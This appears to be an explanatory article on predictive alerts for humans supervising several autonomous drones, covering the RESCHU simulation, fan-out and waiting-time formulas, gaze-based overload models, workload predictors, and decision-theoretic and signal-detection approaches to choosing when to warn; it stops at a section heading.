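# Predictive alerts for human supervisors of autonomous systems: when to warn, and whether warnings prevent damage

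## Supervising several autonomous vehicles and the problem of overload

A predictive alert warns the supervisor of autonomous machines when a model predicts that the supervisor will not deal with a threat in time. Most research on these alerts concerns drones, which fly their routes by themselves but still need a human operator to change a route, choose a target or judge a camera image. When one operator supervises several drones, two or three can need help within the same half minute.

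Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish manual control, in which a person flies the aircraft, from supervisory control, in which the person plans and changes goals while the machine flies. A supervisor has to keep every vehicle at or above a minimum level of performance, and so attends only to those that have dropped below it or soon will.

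Employers want one person to supervise several vehicles because it saves staff. However, this raises the supervisor's workload and weakens their grasp of what the robots are doing, according to Wong and Seet in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*. Regulators have been cautious. The US rule for small drones, in eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), forbids anyone to pilot more than one at a time. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, by the drone maker Skydio, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration has waived this rule for police forces and a power utility since September 2025, starting with a waiver that lets one pilot in Las Vegas oversee up to four drones. A broader rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

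Much higher ratios of vehicles to supervisors exist, though the supervisors' jobs can be quite different. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, according to its *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* compares that with a fleet of 3,000 cars, or more than forty per agent. But Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars, so they don't have to spot trouble themselves, which is a large part of what makes drone operators' work difficult. In field studies for a US military research programme, one person supervised 100 air and ground robots, and the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations.

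### Why several threats at once can defeat a competent operator

People solve complex problems one at a time. They can switch quickly, but when two vehicles need thought at once, one has to wait. Suppose three drones are heading into danger, with 20, 35 and 40 seconds left, and each needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. An operator who notices all three dangers, makes no mistakes and works in order of urgency saves the first drone at 15 seconds and the second at 30, but would finish with the third at 45, five seconds too late. No other order would save all three, because the work takes 45 seconds in total and the last deadline is at 40 seconds.

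More often the operator doesn't see everything. Researchers call a person's grasp of events situation awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for controlling drone fleets, gives the usual three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. As a fleet grows, the operator has to alternate between single drones and the mission as a whole, often across separate camera feeds, data panels and maps. While studying a camera image, the operator may not notice a threat that appears on the map until it is too late.

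Overload here means that demands exceed what the operator can attend to. It can't be observed directly, so the research described below treats failure to act on a threat in time as a sign of it. This sign is imperfect because a bored operator can also miss a threat, with the same damage as when an overloaded operator misses one. Cummings and Mitchell point out that awareness also drops when workload is low, through boredom and complacency.

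### The RESCHU task

Most of the direct evidence on predictive alerts comes from a single simulation, RESCHU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles). A Navy pilot designed it, and the US Naval Research Laboratory ran a version in which all the drones were identical, despite the name. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works.

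The screen has a map on the right, and a window for camera images at the upper left with a status panel below it. Five drones move across the map at a fixed speed of 5.2 pixels per second. There are always seven targets on the map, and eighteen circular hazard areas. The software sends each drone to a target in a straight line, even if a hazard is in the way. It draws this line on the map, so an operator who looks can tell for certain whether a drone's present course crosses a hazard. To avoid a hazard, the operator gives the drone a different target or adds waypoints that lead it around.

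Every four seconds, one of the hazards jumps to a new random position, at least about 50 pixels from any drone. A drone covers that distance in roughly ten seconds, so a safe course can suddenly lead into a hazard only about ten seconds away.

When a drone reaches its target, the target flashes red until the operator engages it. A photograph then opens, and the operator follows written instructions to find an object in it, such as a ship or a car. During the search, the operator cannot enter anything on the map, and all the other drones keep flying. Once the operator finds the object, the drone receives a new random target and flies toward it in a straight line, which may cross a hazard.

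Each time a drone enters a hazard, it counts as one damage incident. The experimenters told participants to prevent as much damage and engage as many vehicles as possible. These goals conflict because each search takes some seconds, during which the operator can't steer any drone. Someone who opens a photograph just before a hazard appears in front of another drone may lose the whole ten seconds without being careless.

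The task is useful for research because damage is easy to count, but it is also artificial. Vehicles that planned their own routes around charted hazards would leave the supervisor with fewer threats, and probably more unusual ones. The RESCHU software also has perfect knowledge of where the hazards are, which no real sensor provides. In the experiments that Gartenberg and colleagues report, the operators were undergraduates who had just taken a tutorial of about ten minutes.

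### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Before anyone tried to predict overload during a task, researchers tried to work out in advance how many vehicles one person could handle. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, built their answer on two quantities. Neglect time is how long, on average, an operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. Fan-out, the estimated maximum number of vehicles for one operator, follows from the two:

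fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, the operator can deal with one drone, leave it unattended for 60 seconds, and deal with four others at 15 seconds each before the first needs attention again. The operator can therefore supervise five drones, and the "+ 1" in the formula stands for the first one.

Crandall and colleagues present the result as an upper bound that applies only to identical, independent vehicles. For a mixed team, they instead test whether each robot's neglect time leaves the operator long enough to attend to the rest of the team. Neglect time and interaction time both depend on more than the machine. Neglect time is shorter in cluttered surroundings and when the designer requires a higher standard of performance. Interaction time includes the time taken to switch between robots,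 because an operator who returns to a neglected robot must first work out what state it is in, and its performance may keep falling meanwhile.

The formula's limit of five drones also leaves the operator in the example no time to rest or look around, because five drones at 15 seconds each fill the whole 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance degraded significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would keep this operator busy for 80% of the cycle and three for 60%, so the safe number by that standard is three.

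### The waiting times that cut the estimate

Cummings and Mitchell objected that the formula describes a perfect operator, who notices every problem at once and is always free to take it up. Real vehicles wait, and they distinguish three kinds of wait:

- Interaction wait: the vehicle waits while the operator, already attending to it, works out what to do and gives the command.
- Queue wait: the operator is busy with another vehicle.
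- Wait from lost situation awareness: the operator hasn't realised that the vehicle needs anything.

Interaction time already contains the interaction wait. Queue waits and unnoticed waits come on top, and they join interaction time under the line:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the drones in the example wait an average of 15 seconds for the operator's attention, the estimate falls from five vehicles to three (60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3).

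To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, supervise four simulated drones on a strike mission. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. Waits from lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, against 82 for interaction and 35 for queues. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When the researchers put the measured waits into the formula for the harder session, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's type of decision support. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

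An alert can shorten the time in which a threat goes unnoticed, but it gives the operator no extra time to work, so it would have made no difference in the example of the three endangered drones. If most of the waiting occurs because the operator has not noticed the threat, then most of the lost time is the kind that an alert could recover.

That condition is very uncertain, because only three people used each version of the decision support, and the researchers warn against generalising from so few. They also inferred that operators had lost awareness when a problem was open and they were doing nothing about it or anything else. This measure could wrongly include an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking it over.

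In the experiment, forecasts of busy periods gave operators one more thing to attend to. One version of the software searched the schedule for coming periods in which several drones would need the operator at once, highlighted them and suggested changes. Operators with this version spent their free moments trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of the drones, and built up long queues in the harder session. Cummings and Mitchell describe them as cognitively saturated.

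### From a capacity limit to an alert

A planner can use a fan-out estimate to decide before a mission how many drones to give one person. But the estimate rests on averages, so it can't predict when a particular operator is about to overlook a drone. An operator with five drones may have nothing to do one minute and face three simultaneous threats the next. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) therefore turned the ideas behind fan-out into a model that runs during the task. It predicts whether the operator will fail to keep a drone out of a hazard, based on the changing time pressure and where the operator is looking. In the paper's test, alerts based on the model cut the damage rate by about half compared with no alerts.

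A simpler system, which needs no model of the operator, issues a hazard-triggered alert as soon as a threat exists, whatever the operator is doing. In RESCHU, this happens when a drone's course first crosses a hazard. A predictive alert usually comes later, because it is issued only when the model gives a high enough probability that the operator won't act in time. When Gartenberg and colleagues ran both kinds in RESCHU, the average lead time, the interval between the alert and when damage would occur, was about 41 seconds for hazard-triggered alerts and 27 seconds for predictive ones.

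How much the extra seconds matter depends on how often alerts are pointless, which can happen in two ways. Suppose drone 3 is heading for a hazard 40 seconds ahead, and the hazard flashes on the map to warn the operator. If the hazard jumps to the other side of the map twelve seconds later, the alert was a false alarm, because the threat would never have materialised. If the hazard stays where it is, but the operator had already seen it and was about to add a waypoint when the flashing began, the alert was unnecessary because the operator would have handled the threat anyway. A miss occurs when the system gives no alert and the drone flies into the hazard, for example while the operator is absorbed in examining a photograph. If the system does give an alert and the drone is still damaged, this is not a miss, and the fault lies in the timing of the alert or in the operator's response.

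False alarms are likely in this task because a hazard can move before the drone reaches it. Suppose the software moves one hazard at a time, chosen at random from all eighteen. A hazard 40 seconds ahead of a drone then has ten chances to jump before contact, and the probability that it jumps at least once is 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. At 27 seconds, it has only six or seven chances, and the probability is around 30%. Warning later also reduces unnecessary alerts, since the operator has more time to deal with the threat unprompted.

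Unnecessary alerts are much harder to count than false alarms. The simulation records every jump of a hazard, so a researcher can check whether a threat went away by itself. But when the operator steers drone 3 to safety after an alert, the record doesn't show whether the alert prompted the action. To find out, researchers would have to compare operators who receive alerts with operators who don't.

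## Predicting when an operator will miss a threat

To issue a predictive alert, software has to estimate whether this particular operator will steer this particular drone away from a hazard in time. The dynamic operator overload model makes that estimate from three measurements. As Gartenberg and colleagues explain, each one stands for a quantity from the fan-out formula:

- Neglect time: the interval between the moment when a drone's course first crosses a hazard and the moment when the drone will reach it.
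- Wait from lost situation awareness: the time the operator takes to look at the objects involved in the threat.
- Queue wait: the number of fixations on irrelevant objects. A fixation is a short period in which the gaze rests on one place.

The model replaces the formula's average waits with measurements an eye tracker can record during the task. For example, many glances elsewhere suggest a long queue.

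None of the model's inputs represents interaction time, how long the operator takes to fix a problem. This probably matters little in RESCHU, where every hazard calls for the same kind of course change. If some problems took five seconds to fix and others two minutes, the operator would need earlier warning of the slow ones, but the model's inputs would not distinguish them.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, argues that neglect time mixes up what the robot can do with how the human behaves, which makes fan-out estimates too optimistic. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the overload model, because its neglect time is based on the drone's course and speed, and the operator's behaviour is measured separately through the two gaze measurements.

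To get those measurements, Gartenberg and colleagues used an eye tracker that recorded gaze 250 times a second. They counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within a radius of 50 pixels for 60 milliseconds. Each fixation then has to be matched to an object on the map. In their gaze analysis, the researchers treated a drone, its hazard and its target as one cluster. If the model groups them the same way, it will count an operator who looks only at the target as having looked at the threat, even if the operator didn't notice the hazard in between.

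### From three measurements to a flashing hazard

Every 500 milliseconds, the software puts updated measurements into an equation that gives the probability that the drone will be damaged. When the probability reaches a set threshold, the hazard, normally a yellow circle, starts flashing blue. It keeps flashing, even if the operator looks at it, until the operator removes the danger or the drone enters the hazard.

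Gartenberg and colleagues don't print the equation, its coefficients, the threshold or the accuracy of the predictions, and neither does the published abstract of the paper by Breslow and colleagues. But a standard way to turn several measurements into a probability is logistic regression, and a made-up example shows how a model of this kind could behave. Suppose the software first calculates a score:

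score = −1 + 0.1 × (seconds before the operator first looks at the threat) + 0.05 × (irrelevant fixations) − 0.1 × (neglect time in seconds)

It then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of damage = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A drone is on course to reach a hazard in 40 seconds, and the operator is making three fixations a second on other things. Until the operator looks at the hazard, the time to first look keeps rising. The table compares this operator with one who glanced at the hazard after five seconds but did nothing about it.

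| Seconds since the threat appeared | Irrelevant fixations | Probability of damage, no look yet | Probability of damage, one look at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 60 | 50% | 18% |
| 30 | 90 | 92% | 50% |

With a 50% threshold, the operator who never looked gets an alert with 20 seconds left, and the one who glanced gets it with 10 seconds left. A hazard-triggered alert would have reached both operators at the start. A lower threshold would give them more time but also cause more unnecessary alerts.

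The predicted probability of a miss also keeps rising for an operator who has glanced at the threat, which makes sense because someone who sees a threat and turns to something else may forget to come back. If the operator does act, the drone's course no longer crosses the hazard, so no prediction is needed.

### Where the model came from and how its authors tested it

The same laboratory had already used eye movements to predict a much simpler mistake. In *Predicting Postcompletion Errors using Eye Movements*, Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2008) studied errors in which a person finishes the main part of a task but forgets the last step, such as taking the original document out of a photocopier. Ratwani and Trafton (2011) tested the resulting model on two different tasks using a receiver-operating characteristic analysis, which shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the errors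 a model catches and how often it warns when no error is coming. They then built and tested a live version.

Predicting a missed step in the photocopying task is easier than predicting a missed threat in RESCHU. The last step of a photocopying task is always the same, so the software can be set up in advance to check for that action at the right time. With several drones, a threat can appear anywhere on the map at any time, and the operator may have good reasons to deal with another threat first.

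In *Single operator, multiple robots*, Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010) applied the approach to one operator in charge of several robots, using eye movements to model the operator's situation awareness. McCurry and Trafton later developed the overload model with Breslow and Gartenberg. That model predicts damage, which is easier to record than awareness.

According to Breslow and colleagues, the model "generalized well to variants of the baseline task". This is encouraging because a model can fit one set of recordings closely and then fail when conditions change. But the abstract doesn't give details on how much the variants differed from the original or how far the error rate rose, and they were all variants of one simulated task. A control room where threats develop over minutes, or appear on five separate screens, would be a much harder test.

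Gartenberg and colleagues used the finished model live with two further groups of students who weren't in the original paper, and included 67 of them in their analysis. They measured damage and responses to the alerts, but didn't report how many of the model's predictions were correct.

### Predictors based on scanning patterns

The overload model uses gaze in relation to one threat, while other research has examined how people spread their gaze over the whole display. In *Scan-based eye tracking measures are predictive of workload transition performance*, Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022) had 60 student naval aviators watch up to 16 drone video feeds for targets. Each feed was active for ten seconds at a time. About every 20 seconds, the students also had to reroute a drone, deal with a fuel leak or answer a chat message.

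The researchers raised the workload by increasing the number of active feeds from a few to between 13 and 16. They added the feeds slowly and one at a time in one version of the scenario, in larger steps in another, and all at once in the third. They then tested whether five measures of gaze could account for changes in how quickly and accurately the students spotted targets.

The most consistent measure was stationary gaze entropy, which shows how evenly a person's gaze shifts are spread over the panels of the display. If p_i is the share of shifts that land on panel i, the entropy is

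H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and dividing it by log₂ of the number of panels puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. On a display with five panels, someone whose gaze goes to each of them equally often scores 1. If half the shifts go to the video panel and the rest are divided equally among the other four, the score is about 0.86.

Entropy significantly predicted performance at all three speeds of transition. Higher entropy isn't necessarily better, because looking at everything equally often is a poor use of attention when one task matters most. Devlin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people had lower entropy and multitasked better while the workload was changing than while it was constant.

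"Predictor" here has its statistical meaning. Devlin and colleagues calculated each gaze measure over a whole 15-minute scenario and related it to performance in that same scenario. A live system couldn't use these values during the scenario because they are only known once it ends. The models also describe the students they were fitted to, which is different from forecasting how a new student will perform.

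Averages of this kind also lose the exact time of each look. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, discuss measures that add up how long a pilot looks at each instrument. These capture general habits, but for safety it can matter more whether the pilot looked at the autothrottle mode after it changed and stopped managing the airspeed. Similarly, an operator can scan well for 15 minutes and still not look at drone 3 in the 20 seconds when it faces a threat. The overload model suits alerts better in this respect because it starts timing when a particular threat appears.

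### Predictors based on actions and physiological signals

Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson used the timing of operators' actions, rather than eye tracking, as data in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*. In their NASA simulation, each pilot supervised 12 drones delivering food around San Diego. Sometimes part of the airspace closed, for example at the fire department's request, and the pilot had to reroute two or four drones.

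After each trial, the pilots rated their workload on several scales. A classifier trained to predict from a pilot's actions whether a rating was in the upper or lower half was right 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for time pressure and 64% for frustration, compared with about 50% for guessing. One of the most useful inputs was how long the pilot took to send the first new route.

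These figures are probably too favourable. Twelve pilots took part, but the researchers changed the scenario after the first two and analysed only the other ten, each of whom flew four trials. They tested the classifier by repeatedly splitting the data at random into training and test sets. Trials from the same pilot could therefore appear in both sets, so patterns specific to that pilot could have improved the results. A stricter test would train on nine pilots, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each pilot.

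They also tried every combination of seven inputs with nine ways of dividing the data, and reported the most accurate of the resulting 1,143 versions for each scale. With so little data, some versions will do well by luck.

Even a reliable classifier of this type would come too late for the current threat, because the time to the first new route is known only once the pilot has sent one, and by then the pilot has noticed the problem. The measure could still usefully show how the last few minutes have gone. Chandarana and colleagues leave real-time use to future work, and their aim for it is different. They want software to suggest that the pilot hand some drones to a colleague when workload becomes critical.

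Because of the pandemic, the pilots also had to watch the screen over a video link and speak their commands to a researcher, who carried them out. Some of the measured delay must have come from talking and listening.

The body produces physiological signals all the time, so a system that uses them doesn't have to wait for the operator to act. Devlin and colleagues cite studies in which electrical activity in certain brain areas increased with workload, but add that such recordings can be hard to interpret when the workload is changing. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to classify the mental workload of operators in a simulated surveillance task. Combining sources makes sense because each is ambiguous alone. For example, a racing heart may come from effort or alarm, and what the operator is doing at that moment helps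 to tell which.

### Gaze-based systems in 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems use live gaze data without a statistical forecast. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested a simple rule in a simulated command centre. Each of the 25 participants, mostly young people in military training, commanded three simulated drone operators on a mission to protect a convoy. If the commander didn't look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds of a critical event, such as the loss of a drone, the software showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box.

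Participants performed significantly better with these cues. But the rule doesn't predict whether the commander would have noticed later, or how much time is left. Applied to RESCHU, it would warn about an unseen hazard after three seconds, whether the drone was 10 or 40 seconds away. This makes it much more like a hazard-triggered alert than like the overload model. It does have the advantage of needing no training, so it can't fail by being fitted to the wrong group of people.

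Other recent work tries to measure awareness. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response* (2025) considers only whether pilots know where their drones are, because overall awareness is so hard to define and measure. In *Developing Eye Movement-based Situation Awareness Measurement in Multi-Module Operation*, Kim and Kim (2026) are developing a gaze-based measure for nuclear plants where one operator supervises several small reactors at once. A predictive alert could one day use a measure of awareness, but researchers would still have to establish how low awareness must fall before operators start to miss things.

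All these methods assume that looking at something is a sign of dealing with it. People can look straight at a change without noticing it. They can also notice a flashing object in their peripheral vision. Jei and colleagues found that participants who looked longer and more often at critical areas tended to perform worse, perhaps because they were struggling to understand what they saw. In the overload model, the time to first look ends when the operator looks at the threat, even if the operator has not understood the danger.

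Eye trackers also fail on some people. Gartenberg and colleagues discarded the data of 14 out of 81 students because the tracker recorded poorly or not at all. Devlin and colleagues had usable trials from 40 of their 60 aviators after excluding anyone with more than a fifth of the gaze data missing. Researchers can drop such participants, but an alert system in a control room needs a fallback for when it loses track of the operator's eyes, such as hazard-triggered alerts, which need no gaze data.

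### High workload and missed threats

A workload meter can be a poor predictor of missed threats, even though busy people overlook things. A skilled operator may work very hard for five minutes and still handle every threat, so alerts triggered by workload would all be unnecessary. The meter may also read close to zero while a bored operator misses the only threat in an hour.

Performance is only loosely related to workload. In the studies that Devlin et al. (2021) review, performance after a change in workload sometimes improved, sometimes got worse, sometimes stayed the same, and sometimes fluctuated. One explanation they discuss is that people regulate their effort, and can keep performance steady as the work gets harder if they judge its demands correctly and still have effort in reserve. A change in workload can also affect how someone performs later, which Devlin et al. call a workload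 history effect.

*What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making* gives a more direct example, a radar experiment in which people judged how threatening aircraft were while researchers recorded their eye movements and pupils. Over almost 10,000 judgements, these data explained 77.9% of the variation in how long a decision took, but they didn't predict whether the decision was correct. They were better at explaining differences between people. That limits their use for alerts, which have to identify the particular threat a person is about to miss. Knowing that someone is generally a weak operator might instead help an employer decide how many drones to assign them.

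Workload can also stay level while awareness changes. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored hazards around a simulated self-driving car and a drone. They reported better awareness, but no higher workload, when a vibrating vest indicated where the hazards were than when they used screens alone. Participants rated themselves after each trial, so the results don't prove that they would have caught more threats. But if the vest did improve awareness, measuring workload would not have detected the improvement.

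A workload estimate is a single figure for the operator, so it can't show which of five drones needs attention. It is better suited to decisions about the whole job, such as transferring drones to another operator, as Chandarana and colleagues propose. The overload model calculates a probability for each threat, so the software can select which hazard to flash.

### Why accurate predictions may not make useful alerts

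Researchers usually develop a predictor on recorded sessions, in which they already know which threats ended in damage. The percentage of correct predictions on these sessions can be misleading. Suppose that operators, without help, fail to prevent damage from four of 100 threats. A program that never predicts damage is right 96% of the time but prevents no damage. Another program flags ten threats, including three of those four. With seven false alarms and one miss, it is right only 92% of the time, but it gives the operator a chance to save three drones.

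Predictions get easier as the damage gets closer. Almost any model will be right half a second before a drone enters a hazard, but the operator can't act on a warning that late. A useful test would report how many of the missed threats the model identifies with, say, 10 or 20 seconds left. Even 10 seconds may not be enough in RESCHU if the operator has a photograph open.

Recordings made without alerts also can't show how operators behave once they have alerts. Operators who trust the alerts may check the map less often, so they would take longer to look at each threat and fixate more often on other things. The model would then receive gaze patterns that were rare in the sessions used to build it. Its estimated probability of a miss could be too high for operators who are calmly waiting for an alert, or too low for those who have stopped checking the map.

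Accuracy becomes hard to measure once the alerts are live, because a correct prediction looks wrong in the record if the alert leads the operator to save the drone. An alert about one drone can also distract the operator from another. If the operator responds to a flashing hazard and saves drone 3 while drone 5 flies into a different hazard, total damage is no lower.

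## The theory of when to warn

A model like the overload model produces a probability of damage, but its designers still have to decide how high the probability must be before the hazard starts flashing. That depends on how bad the damage would be, how much a pointless interruption costs, and whether the operator still has time to act. Decision theory combines these in a short rule with four quantities:

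- p: the probability that the drone enters the hazard if the operator gets no alert.
- r(t): the probability that an alert with t seconds left saves a drone that would otherwise enter the hazard.
- D: the cost of a damage incident.
- c: the cost of an unneeded alert, which can be either a false alarm or an unnecessary alert.

If the software gives no alert, the expected cost is pD. If it gives one, damage still occurs with probability p(1 − r(t)), because the operator would have failed and the alert doesn't help. With probability 1 − p, the alert is unneeded and costs c. The alert is worth giving when this adds up to less than the cost of no alert:

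p(1 − r(t))D + (1 − p)c < pD

Collecting the terms with D on the right leaves (1 − p)c < p r(t)D, and solving for p gives the alert threshold:

p > c / (c + r(t)D)

Only the ratio of D to c matters, so a designer can express damage in interruptions instead of money. Suppose one damage incident is as bad as 20 interruptions. If an alert now would prevent the damage 95% of the time, the software should give it whenever p is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If the operator has so little time left that an alert would work only 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 33%.

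The harm done by an unneeded alert can change from one minute to the next. Hansman's MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, give the example of engine-fire alerts in airliners. A false alarm is especially harmful during take-off, so the aircraft suppresses these alerts until take-off is over. An interruption also does more harm when a drone operator is about to identify an object in a photograph than when the operator is idle.

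An alert can even cause damage. Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, call this an induced incident. For example, a driver warned of a collision that was never going to happen might swerve and hit another car. In RESCHU, an operator might hurriedly add a waypoint that leads the drone through a second hazard. If 1% of unneeded alerts caused damage, and the damage was as bad as 20 interruptions, the average harm from an unneeded alert would rise by a fifth.

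### The value of waiting

The rule compares alerting now with never alerting, but software that updates its prediction every half second can also wait and decide again. As it waits, p becomes more informative, because the hazard may move away or the operator may deal with it, but r(t) falls.

Winder and Kuchar give the example of an aircraft approaching a mountain. The alerting system cannot determine whether the autopilot will climb over the mountain or fly into it. An immediate alert would be safe but perhaps unnecessary. A little later, the aircraft will either have started to climb or not, so the system should wait if there will still be room to escape then. They add that real situations usually have no clear moment at which the two paths separate.

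Waiting can be better even when p is already well above the threshold. In an invented example, a drone is 40 seconds from a hazard, p is 30%, an alert would work 95% of the time, and damage is again as bad as 20 interruptions. Alerting now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 1 interruption, compared with 6 for never alerting.

Suppose the software waits until 25 seconds are left. In 60% of cases, the threat has gone by then because the hazard moved or the operator steered away. In the other 40%, p has risen to 75%. If an alert still works 90% of the time, the expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × (0.75 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.7 interruptions, so waiting is better. If the later alert works only 80% of the time, the expected cost rises to 1.3 interruptions, and the software should alert at once. The two options are equal when the later alert works 85% of the time.

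With many chances to decide, a designer can calculate the best policy backwards from the last moment at which an alert could help:

lowest expected cost now = the smaller of (cost of alerting now) and (average lowest cost at the next update)

Winder and Kuchar use a general form of this method, called a Markov decision process, which chooses the action with the highest expected value while allowing for later decisions. In simulated encounters between two aircraft, it did as well as or better than existing methods at limiting incidents and unnecessary alerts. Those methods assume that the system will stick to one course of action.

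The drawback is computation, because the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of the overload model's three inputs into 20 levels would give 8,000 states for one threat, but more than 10^19 for five simultaneous threats. Treating each drone separately avoids this growth, but ignores that the drones compete for the same operator.

That competition also affects r(t), because an alert gives a busy operator no extra time to work. The basic rule would account for this only if r(t) reflected all of the operator's other tasks.

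### How quickly an alert loses its value

How long the software can wait before warning depends on the shape of r(t). Hansman's slides, which draw on the work of James Kuchar, include an example distribution of human response times for use in designing car alerts. The most common time is 1.07 seconds, but the distribution has a long tail of slower responses. If its stated dispersion of 0.49 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, 26% of drivers would respond within one second, 78% within two, 95% within three, and 99% within four. Shortening the warning from four seconds to three would therefore reduce the share of drivers who respond in time by only 4 percentage points, while shortening it from two to one would reduce it by 52.

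A distracted or sceptical driver can take much longer to react. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones (2007) considers a car travelling at 60 miles an hour toward a stationary object. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs a warning about 290 feet away, while one who takes 3 seconds needs it 420 feet away. For a RESCHU operator, r(t) probably starts to fall much earlier, because the operator may have a photograph open when the alert appears.

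One way to use this curve is to ignore p and alert at the last moment when an escape is still reasonably safe. Hansman describes similar systems for aircraft on parallel approaches, which alert as soon as something threatens the safe escape path, and notes that they give the designer less control over false alarms. In RESCHU, the equivalent would be a timer that makes a hazard flash when, say, 20 seconds remain. It would need no eye tracker and would still avoid alerts about hazards that move early or that the operator deals with promptly. A gaze-based model therefore has to do better than a timer to justify the eye tracker.

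### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, describes how well a detector can separate two kinds of event. A radar receiver always picks up some noise, and an echo from an aircraft makes a strong reading more likely but not certain. An operator who reports every faint reading will find nearly all the aircraft but will also mistake a lot of noise for aircraft.

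A predictive alert system uses a model to score each threat and sends an alert when the score is above a threshold. The alerts are meant to catch threats that would end in damage without one. Suppose the scores of these threats follow a bell curve, and the scores of all other threats follow a bell curve of the same width with an average two standard deviations lower. A threshold halfway between the two averages catches 84% of the threats that need an alert and flags 16% of the rest. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation catches 93% but flags 31% of the rest. Raising it by the same amount from the halfway point flags only 7% of the rest but catches 69% of the threats that need an alert.

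The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of important threats a system catches against the share of other threats it wrongly flags, at every threshold. Ratwani and Trafton used it to test their model of forgotten steps, and Metz, in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, recommends it for medical images in place of a single accuracy figure. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve. To catch more of the important threats without flagging more of the others, the designer needs a better model or better information.

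The term "false alarm" can cause confusion. Signal detection theory applies it to every alert issued when no failure is coming, so the theory's "false alarm rate" also includes unnecessary alerts.

### Kuchar's operating characteristic curve

The ROC curve measures how well a system detects threats, but not what happens afterwards. Two systems that identify the same threats can have identical ROC curves even if one gives the operator 30 seconds to act and the other gives three. Hansman considers a simple ROC curve adequate for threats inside a machine, such as an engine fire or low oil pressure. For traffic and terrain, he recommends the system operating characteristic (SOC) curve, which Kuchar published in 1996, because it accounts for the vehicle's path and the human response.

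The SOC curve shows the probability that an alert is successful on the vertical axis and the probability that it is unnecessary on the horizontal axis. In Winder and Kuchar's definitions, an alert is successful if no incident follows it, and unnecessary if no incident would have occurred without it. An alert can therefore be both. If alerts never cause damage, the two probabilities follow from the quantities in the decision rule:

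probability that the alert is unnecessary = 1 − p

probability that the alert is successful = (1 − p) + p r(t)

The table follows an invented threat that nobody deals with, so p keeps rising as the drone approaches the hazard.

| Seconds left | p | r(t) | Alert unnecessary | Alert successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 95% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 25 | 40% | 90% | 60% | 96% |
| 15 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 79% |
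| 5 | 95% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

On the plot, the threat starts near the upper right corner, where an alert is very likely to succeed but probably unnecessary. It moves left and then drops toward the lower left corner, where damage is certain with or without an alert. The ideal point for an alert is the upper left corner, where it is certain to be both necessary and successful.

An alert reduces the probability of damage by the difference between the last two columns, which is 9.5 percentage points at 40 seconds, 49 at 15 seconds, and 9.5 at 5 seconds. The difference is zero on the diagonal of the plot. Below the diagonal, an alert would be more likely to cause an incident than to prevent one.

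The decision rule also has a simple form on this plot. An alert is worth giving if

probability of success > probability of being unnecessary × (1 + c/D)

With damage as bad as 20 interruptions, the alert passes this test in all four rows of the table. If it were only as bad as two, the alert at 40 seconds would fail, because 90% × 1.5 is more than 99.5%.

In *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, Kuchar (1997) builds SOC curves from probabilistic models of the sensors, the vehicle and the human response. A designer can use them to set the threshold or to estimate how much a more accurate sensor would help. To choose a single alert time for many threats, Jones recommends the point where the slope of the curve equals the harm from an unnecessary alert divided by the harm from a missed detection. Up to that point, the damage prevented by a slightly earlier alert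 outweighs the extra interruptions.

### Why most alerts can be unneeded when failures are rare

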